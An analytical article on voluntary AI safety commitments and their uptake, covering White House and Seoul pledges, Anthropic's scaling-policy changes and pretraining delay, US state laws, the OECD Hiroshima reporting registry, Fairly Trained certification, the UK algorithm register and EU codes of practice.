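Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

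| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The average across all 16 companies was just over half. (The paper prints Adobe's score as 36.7 percent, but its averages only work out if Adobe scored 50.)

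Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, and none met all three indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. All 16 reported what their models could do, which any company would want to advertise even without a commitment.

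A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. The commitment to guard weights also suited several signatories badly, because they mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to guard. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three indicators on weights, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the companies that published nothing.

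Some scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even where a company's other conduct undermined the same goal.

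The scores also can't show whether signing changed the companies' behavior, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023 or similar companies that hadn't signed. OpenAI might have met 25 of the 30 indicators even if it hadn't signed.

### Why early signatories scored higher

The July signatories outscored the September group by 24 percentage points. The July group had two more months to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were closer to what the July group was already doing.

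Being a large developer of advanced models seems to have mattered more than signing early. Inflection signed in July but scored below the average for September signatories. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of advanced AI, and they had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent.

American utilities chose when to join the Climate Challenge, so a late signature was a clue to a company's motives. But the White House invited AI companies in rounds, starting with the most prominent developers, so a September signature may only mean that the company was invited in September. Apple had less than six months between signing and the end of the scoring period, which may partly explain its score of 13 percent.

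### Promises too vague to break

A company can keep a loosely worded promise without doing much. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signatures, gives the example of rewards for reporting flaws. OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programmes excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies, thought even a programme with such gaps "arguably complies with the commitment."

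Stein-Perlman also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, a capability the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, a possible first step towards self-replication. Whether that kept the promise depends on how strictly one reads it, and the White House had appointed nobody to decide.

Outsiders could more easily check a promise made at the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, because its meaning was clear. Four major developers agreed to let government testers examine models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute that access.

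### Seoul: a promise to publish a framework

The British and South Korean governments gathered another 16 signatures at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had all signed at the White House, signed again. They were joined by xAI and the six foreign companies that had not signed at the White House. The British government's page on the scheme, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), updated on 7 February 2025, records that more organisations joined later.

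Each signatory promised to publish a *frontier safety framework* by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does if it finds them. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies also promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not mitigate.

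The commitment to publish a framework is easier to check than most of the White House commitments, because anyone can see whether the framework is on the company's website. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Sixteen companies had promised one in Seoul and others had joined since, so at most three quarters had published one by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the summit opened, so the Seoul pledge can have prompted at most nine of the 12.

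A count in late 2026 would be a weaker measure of the Seoul pledge's effect, because companies may have published frameworks this year for other reasons. California has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026, and a European code includes a similar provision.

The published frameworks also commit the companies to different things. Meta's, from February 2025, committed the company to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that Meta couldn't reduce. OpenAI's April 2025 revision, unlike Meta's framework, explicitly let the company relax its own requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both documents satisfy the promise to publish, and both leave the company itself to judge whether a model is dangerous enough for the rules to apply.

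### Cheap to sign, expensive to keep

A company considers the burden of signing when it signs, but the burden of keeping the promise comes only later and depends heavily on its rivals. The two burdens can differ greatly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that signing brings a company goodwill worth 5 from governments, customers and staff, and that there is a one-in-five chance it later builds a model so dangerous that it has to hold the model back or break its word.

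A company that holds its model back loses 10 if its rivals do the same, and 60 if they carry on and take its customers. If it breaks the promise, it loses 20 in trust.

| What happens if the model is dangerous | Cost at that point | Expected value of signing |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its promise and rivals hold back too | 10 | 5 − 0.2 × 10 = +3 |
| The company breaks its promise | 20 | 5 − 0.2 × 20 = +1 |
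| The company keeps its promise and rivals carry on | 60 | 5 − 0.2 × 60 = −7 |

A company that plans to break its word gains 1 by signing, while a company that would keep its word whatever the consequences, but doubts that its rivals would, loses 7 and should stay out. This adverse selection arises because nobody checks at signing whether a company is sincere.

A company can also sign in good faith, expecting its rivals to hold back, and still break its promise when it sees them carry on. At that point it would lose 60 by keeping the promise and 20 by breaking it.

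Raising the penalty to 70 would make every company that signed keep its promise. But a company that expected its rivals to carry on would refuse to sign, since its best outcome if it signed would be −7. A tough voluntary pledge therefore risks losing members, as other strict schemes do. A rule that applies to every developer avoids this problem because it makes rivals hold back too and lowers the cost of compliance to 10.

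### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of model capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

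On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that drops this commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post that also claimed some successes for the old policy. It had pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company had put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the first version.

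Other parts of the plan had failed. Anthropic had expected that a model reaching one of its capability levels would persuade other companies and governments to act, but in practice it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

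Anthropic had also hoped governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company, but politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. At its higher levels, the old policy called for security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the top security standard "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

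The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would certainly meet them. It rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This counts in its favour, since quietly redefining the levels would have drawn less criticism.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the invented example, this is a company that expected to lose 10 and then faced a loss of 60.

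### What replaced the promise

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The safeguards it can't achieve alone are now industry-wide recommendations.

Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment and other safety work. It grades its own progress towards them and says they are not "hard commitments". It has also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers its models pose and any gap between its safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report with little or no redaction, though Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require this.

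Readers may learn more about Anthropic's models from the Risk Reports than they did from the old policy. The change moves the policy away from promising how the company will act and towards disclosure, which can embarrass a company but can't stop it from training a model.

Anthropic can also change the document whenever it likes. Its list of versions shows that version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, the fourth revision of the new policy in less than five months. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell what the company has promised at any given moment.

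### Would a lone pause have helped?

According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the new policy, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't keep it.

Anthropic's defence depends on how much a lone pause would achieve. If only the leading company pauses, it can delay progress at the frontier by no more than its lead. Suppose Anthropic stops for a year while its closest rival is three months behind. The frontier advances three months later than it otherwise would have, and then the rival leads. If the rival is less careful, the remaining nine months may be more dangerous than if Anthropic had carried on.

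But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to pause matters only if pausing would set the company back, since a company needs no promise to do what already suits it. If everyone expects the leader to abandon its commitment when rivals continue, the commitment gives those rivals no reason to pause. Anthropic had counted on other companies and governments joining it before the commitment became hard to keep, and it withdrew when they hadn't. The old policy had not yet forced it to make the hardest choices, so nobody learned whether a pause would have led others to join.

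The criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself, even as it warns that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers named the February decision among their charges.

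More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Campaigners for a halt to AI development signed alongside people who want to build AI as fast as possible, so the signers can't all have wanted Anthropic to keep its promise to pause. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate, but "quietly" is an odd description of the February change, which the company announced and explained in public.

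Anthropic attracted this campaign because it had promised more than its competitors. The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company." Carlos and Lewis found that companies on a sustainability list kept quiet about being listed for fear of looking hypocritical. An AI company that watched what happened to Anthropic could reasonably decide that a vague promise, or none, is safer than a precise one.

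### A delay that nobody had promised

Twelve days after the statement appeared, Anthropic announced a delay anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the dates as November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts on human intentions and values. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

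*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

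Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors may have thought that a reputation for caution was worth more than six weeks, or that the delay would do the company little harm. One morning's trading in a stock less than two weeks old is too little evidence to tell which.

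The delay weakens the case that a company can't realistically slow down alone, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have kept its old promise. Anthropic chose the length of this delay and can end it when it is satisfied, whereas the old policy tied any pause to required safeguards. From its second version, in October 2024, the old policy also allowed Anthropic to lower those safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures.

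Amodei believes that good practice can spread without binding promises, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. This would explain why rivals copied a policy document within months. It is less likely to make them copy a pause, because losing a few recruits hurts a company less than losing its lead. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

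He now wants legislation that covers everyone, including independent testing and limits on how fast companies may use AI to build better AI.

### California and New York make part of it compulsory

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, turned the promise to publish a framework into a legal duty. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, expanded it in July 2025 into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Industry lobbying then weakened it before it passed, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

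*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may act too late. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. A company must also follow the framework it publishes and publish its reasons for any major change.

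Companies still write the framework themselves, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise little. Anthropic keeps its legal duties apart from its voluntary ones and meets the legal ones partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that these large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, while all developers of covered models must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The public can't obtain the incident reports under the state's public records law.

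| Voluntary promise | What state law now requires |
|---|---|
| Publish a frontier safety framework (Seoul) | Compulsory for large developers in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Share information about risks with government (White House) | New York will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Protect model weights (White House) | New York will require a report if stolen weights lead to death or injury |
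| Hold back a model whose risks the company can't reduce (Seoul) | Left to the company's own framework |

The duties to publish and report are the easiest of these promises to keep. Neither law sets a level of danger at which every developer must stop, so a company that pauses alone still bears the full burden of doing so.

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Three million dollars is at most 0.6 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. A developer that found the duties burdensome might prefer to pay the fine, but publishing a document costs far less, and few companies want a public dispute with a regulator. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law,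 according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53.

Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027, making it the third state with rules for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Whether the state laws last depends partly on Congress, where some politicians want a federal law that would override them. Amodei argues that any federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

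## Hiroshima reports, Fairly Trained and the UK algorithm register: AI lists open to all

The White House chose which companies to ask for safety promises, and most of them signed. The Hiroshima AI Process, set up by the G7 group of large democracies, instead has an open registry where any organisation that develops or uses AI can publish a report on how it manages the risks. Of the 23 companies that signed at the White House or the Seoul summit, only seven had filed a report by the end of November 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce.

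### What a Hiroshima report contains

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the campaign group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists the code's 11 actions, which include assessing risks, securing systems and helping people identify AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for a way to monitor whether companies applied the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire on 20 organisations in 2024 and opened the registry on 7 February 2025.

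The questionnaire covers how an organisation finds and reduces risks, who is responsible for AI inside it, how it handles incidents and what safety research it funds. The OECD publishes the answers in full, without reviewing or verifying them. It tells participants that taking part is not an endorsement of their practices or a certification that they comply with the code.

Reporting takes more effort than signing a pledge. A signatory agrees to a text that someone else wrote, while a reporting company has to describe its own practices and confirm that it has the necessary internal approvals. It also accepts responsibility for anything it discloses by accident, so its lawyers and security staff probably want to read every answer.

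### From 19 reports to 35

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025 and announced them in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Its first review of the answers, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20 organisations. Amazon, Hitachi and three others filed late in the year, bringing the total to 25. It was still 25 on 4 May 2026.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. By 30 November it had published 35 reports in the new format. Sixteen came from organisations that had reported in 2025 and 19 from new ones, so 44 organisations have now reported at least once.

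Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google have filed under version 2.0. Amazon has not, although its 2025 report was only 13 months old at the end of November. Apple, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and xAI have never filed, and neither has any Chinese developer. IBM and Adobe belong to the Partners' Community, a group of organisations that support the Hiroshima process, but haven't filed reports either.

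The number of entries is a poor guide to how much advanced AI the registry covers. OpenAI's report counts as one entry, and so do the reports from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris.

Companies may be much more likely to file a report when their own government encourages it. Japan started the process, and Japanese organisations filed nine of the 25 reports in 2025, while French organisations filed none. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, French organisations filed ten of the 35 new reports. Many of them may not have heard of the registry before then.

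### Who kept the promise to report

The OECD (2026) published the names of the organisations that pledged to use version 2.0. Checking 55 of those names against the reports published by 30 November shows how many of those 55 organisations had kept their pledge.

| | Pledged | Filed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had reported in 2025 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Had never reported | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| **Total** | **55** | **20** | **36%** |

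Organisations with an old report could update it and knew how much work the questionnaire involved. Newcomers had to write a report from scratch, and some may have pledged before anyone there had read the questions closely. Amazon, Mistral, SoftBank and the consultancy Capgemini are among those that pledged but haven't filed.

Organisations that have not yet reported can still do so. The pledge had no binding deadline, though the OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September to be included in its next review. In *Inside AI risk management*, a post on its AI policy blog, the OECD has since said that the review will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027. A count in February 2027 would be fairer to organisations that report late.

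About 15 of the 35 reports came from organisations, including Anthropic, that were not on the list of pledges. Anyone who had used the list to measure uptake in May would therefore have counted too many organisations and missed these.

### What version 2.0 made easier

Business at OECD (2025), which represents companies in the OECD's work, described the original questionnaire as meant for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. A firm that built a scheduling tool on someone else's model could reasonably conclude that it wasn't eligible, or that half the questions didn't apply to it.

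Version 2.0 asks different questions of model developers, application builders and organisations that only use AI, so they no longer face irrelevant ones. The OECD also reduced the paperwork by simplifying the form and adding tick-boxes. This matters most to small firms, because they have no compliance department to do it. Organisations can also refer to tools already listed in an OECD catalogue, so they have less to explain.

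Welcoming small firms and users of AI enlarges the eligible population, so the number of reports can rise while uptake falls. If 25 of 100 eligible organisations reported before and 35 of 10,000 report now, uptake has fallen from 25 percent to 0.35 percent. These pool sizes are invented, but the real pool must have grown far more than the number of reports did. The share of advanced developers that report is a better measure of the registry's success. Of the 23 companies that signed at the White House or in Seoul, version 2.0 added only Cohere.

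The changes all make reporting easier, but they don't increase its benefits. Medical journals turned away unregistered trials, whereas no journal, buyer or regulator turns away an organisation for failing to file a report. Simpler forms also don't address a large developer's worries about what a report might reveal. Meta has the staff to complete a long questionnaire, so the length can hardly explain its absence.

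The tick-boxes have made the reports easier to compare. *Governing agentic AI*, another post on the OECD's blog, examines the 31 reports filed between June and September. Of these, 26 come from organisations that build or use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of the 26 describe specific ways of identifying the risks from agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

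Twenty organisations claim to look for these risks, but nobody verifies their answers. The low figure of eight is somewhat more believable, because an organisation has little reason to hide a precaution, though some may have left one out to save time.

### What participants say they gained

The first participants mostly described benefits inside their own organisations. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications summarises their feedback as better coordination and stronger skills. This is plausible because answering questions about incidents forces the security and product teams to agree on what happens during one. But a company could get them by completing the questionnaire without publishing it, so these benefits explain why participants might be glad they took part better than they explain why participants published their answers.

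Salesforce, a software company that has reported twice, argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the framework reduces fragmentation in AI governance and can help a company compete. If one report satisfied several governments and customers, the saving would be large. For now, though, the OECD tells participants that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework, so companies must still meet their other requirements separately.

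Both kinds of feedback come from organisations that chose to report. The OECD needs to hear from those that looked at the questionnaire and gave up, because they might describe it differently.

CAIDP, which belongs to the Partners' Community, welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability but urged the G7 in June 2025 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. A legal duty to report would bring in the developers that stay away, but ensuring that their answers were true would also require someone with the power to check them.

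### Fairly Trained: a mark for licensed training data

Fairly Trained, a nonprofit, checks applicants before it certifies them. In January 2024 it launched a certification mark for companies that train their generative AI models only on data they have permission to use. Generative models produce text, images or music after training on enormous numbers of human works, which many developers use without asking.

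Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires every item of training data to belong to the developer, be in the public domain worldwide, carry a suitable open licence, or be covered by a contract with a rights holder. A licence from a record label counts as consent, even if the label never asked the individual musician. The developer must also investigate the rights to any data it considers using and keep records of what it used to train each model.

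Fairly Trained refuses to certify a model that relies on fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It regards this as a sign that the people who made the work haven't agreed to its use.

Applicants describe their practices in writing, and Fairly Trained reviews the submission and may ask for more information. Certification is annual, and Fairly Trained expects companies to report any changes to their practices during the year. This reliance on self-reporting leaves some room for dishonesty, as TRUSTe's reliance on websites' own descriptions did.

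Fairly Trained charges companies with less than $100,000 in revenue $150 to apply and $500 a year. Companies with more than $10 million in revenue pay $500 to apply and $6,000 a year. That is less than 0.07 percent of their revenue in the first year, so the fee can't be what deters them.

Fairly Trained said it had certified nine companies by its launch. Five more soon followed, including makers of a language model and a speech tool. Its website listed 13 companies in December 2025, so membership had hardly changed in almost two years. Fairly Trained was still inviting applications in August 2026.

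Twelve of the 13 Fairly Trained members work in music or sound. A music company can train a fairly small model on a catalogue it owns or can license from a few labels. A general chatbot learns from text by millions of authors, most of whom its developer has no practical way to contact. One member, KL3M, does offer language models, which shows that they can be built from licensed text, but not that they can match the leading systems.

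Another rule excludes many smaller firms. Any outside model a company builds on, and any model that generates its synthetic training data, must meet the same standard. A start-up that licenses every recording it uses but writes its lyrics with a chatbot trained on unlicensed books can't certify that product. It would first have to find a certified language model, and there are very few.

### What the absence of large developers adds

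None of the best-known AI developers was on the December 2025 list. To certify, most of them would have to discard models trained on unlicensed work and train new ones, which would cost far more than the $6,000 fee. Fairly Trained lets a company certify a single model, so a large developer could certify just one product, as Nestlé did when it certified Nespresso as a B Corp. But certifying even one model would be awkward for a company arguing in court that it needs no licences.

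Their absence reveals almost nothing new, because these developers defend their practices openly. Court cases have added details that no registry would have obtained. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Director Warned AI Training Could Be 'Largest Theft of Labor'* (2026) reports on newly unredacted papers from publishers' case against Microsoft and OpenAI, showing that the companies' staff described AI training as potentially harmful to creators.

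A missing mark could in principle be informative about an unknown start-up, but too few eligible companies have joined for that. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 small developers use only licensed data, and that 13 of those 200 certify. These totals are invented.

| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only licensed data | 13 | 187 | 200 |
| Some unlicensed data | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| **Total** | **13** | **987** | **1,000** |

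Before looking for the mark, a customer would put the chance that a developer uses only licensed data at 20 percent. Finding no mark should lower that estimate only slightly, to 187 out of 987, or 19 percent, whereas a mark raises it to nearly 100 percent if the checks work. Fairly Trained can therefore help customers find developers that use only licensed data, but it is no use for identifying those that don't.

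Court rulings may change who can qualify for the mark. Tangermann (2026), in *Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Material as AI Training Data*, reports that a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence, an AI legal research company, had not made fair use of its training data. One company's case doesn't settle the question for general chatbots. But if courts ruled the same way against the large developers, those companies would have to license their data anyway, and certification would add only the fee and some paperwork. The mark would then be easy to obtain and would mainly distinguish its holders from companies that break the law.

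### The UK's register of government algorithms

Britain has tried making a registry compulsory, though only for public bodies. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, published in November 2021, is a template that public bodies use to describe an algorithmic tool, why they use it and how it affects decisions. The government publishes the completed records online, including one for a tool that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit.

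For the first two years taking part was voluntary, and very few public bodies did. A department gained little by publishing a record, while a journalist could use it to find fault with the tool. Computer Weekly reports that the register held seven records in March 2024, when the government had hundreds of AI-related contracts. Only eight of the 32 organisations that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied with the standard.

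In February 2024 the UK government announced that central departments would have to use the algorithm register. The requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly, with exemptions for matters such as national security.

| Date | Records | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | Government announces the duty (February 2024) |
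| March 2025 | 33 | Government publishes the detailed scope (December 2024) |
| May 2025 | 59 | Spending rules include the duty (February 2025) |
| April 2026 | 125 | Departments meet a target for the end of 2025 |
| August 2026 | 136 | No new target for departments |

### A duty without a date

The announcement alone had little effect, and departments published few records in 2024. The government took until 17 December to publish its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), which defined who had to report what. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records."

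Almost 30 records then appeared in about two months, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). In February 2025 the government also added the duty to its rules for departments' technology spending. This could become a condition of access if officials refuse to approve a project until its record is ready. There is no public evidence of how often they have done so.

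In March 2025, *Use of AI in government*, by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, called progress slow and said too few departments were reporting. The committee had found only 33 records, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*, and asked for an update within six months.

The register grew faster once the work had a deadline. The government committed to publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that departments met the target. The register gained about seven records a month between March 2025 and April 2026. Over the next four months it gained about three a month, based on the 136 records that Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* collected from 73 public bodies.

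The slowdown may also have come simply because departments cleared their backlog, as researchers did when the medical journals' deadline passed, and now have only new tools to add. But the target did not cover arm's-length bodies, the agencies that carry out much of the government's work, and they have had no comparable deadline. The Government Digital Service planned to extend the rollout to more of them and began a campaign in July 2025 to help them list their tools.

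Nobody outside government can calculate uptake, even with a duty to report. Each organisation draws up its own list of relevant tools, and the 2025 target covered only the tools on those lists. A department could therefore report on every tool it had listed but omit others that it had overlooked or judged to have too little influence on decisions to count. Outsiders cannot tell from the register that these tools are missing.

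A department that does nothing also seems to risk little. Hale points out in the newsletter *The Compliance Cut* that the government's guidance requires departments to publish but doesn't specify what happens if they don't. The main penalty may be embarrassment before a parliamentary committee, which matters to a senior official but depends on the committee taking an interest.

Australia's experience suggests that Britain's results could have been worse. Since February 2025, Australian government agencies have had to publish statements on their own websites about how they use AI. ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports research that found many of the statements difficult to locate or uninformative. Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* calls the requirement "binding in theory but toothless in practice", since agencies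 face no penalty and the government keeps no central list of who has complied. British departments faced no stated penalty either, but their records were all in one place, so a committee of MPs could count them and complain that there were only 33.

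## The EU's two AI codes: why Meta refused one and signed the other

The European Union's AI Act carries large fines, unlike Britain's rule on algorithm records. Companies must comply with the Act, but they can show that they do either by signing and following a voluntary code of practice or by convincing the regulator some other way. Meta refused to sign the first code in July 2025 and signed the second a year later.

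### A voluntary way to meet a compulsory duty

The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. General-purpose models, like the ones behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose.

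The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that these powers cover any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €3 billion.

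Independent experts wrote the codes, which turn the Act's general duties into specific measures. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judged each code adequate, so signatories can prove that they comply with the law by following it. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains the consequences of signing or not signing the 2025 code.

| | Signs the code | Doesn't sign |
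|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | By following the code | By other adequate means, which it must report and explain |
| Extra paperwork | Little | Possibly a gap analysis comparing its measures with the code's |
| What the AI Office checks | Mainly whether the company follows the code | Compliance with the Act, possibly with more requests for information and access to models |
| Early shortcomings | The AI Office assumes good faith while the company catches up | No such promise |

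Refusing to sign does not break the law. A signatory can withdraw at any time. It can also opt out of a chapter, but must then show compliance on that subject in another way.

In the other schemes, a company that stays out usually saves the whole cost of meeting the standard. Here it still has to obey the law, so it saves money only if its own way of complying is cheaper than the code's. As an invented example, suppose the code's measures cost €50 million a year and its paperwork €5 million. A company that doesn't sign spends €15 million on paperwork, because it has to justify its own measures and answer more questions, so it saves money only if those measures cost less than €40 million.

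| | Cost of signing | Cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 50 + 5 = 55 | 0 | Refuse |
| The law requires the same measures as the code | 50 + 5 = 55 | 50 + 15 = 65 | Sign |
| The company thinks measures costing 30 satisfy the law | 50 + 5 = 55 | 30 + 15 = 45 | Refuse |

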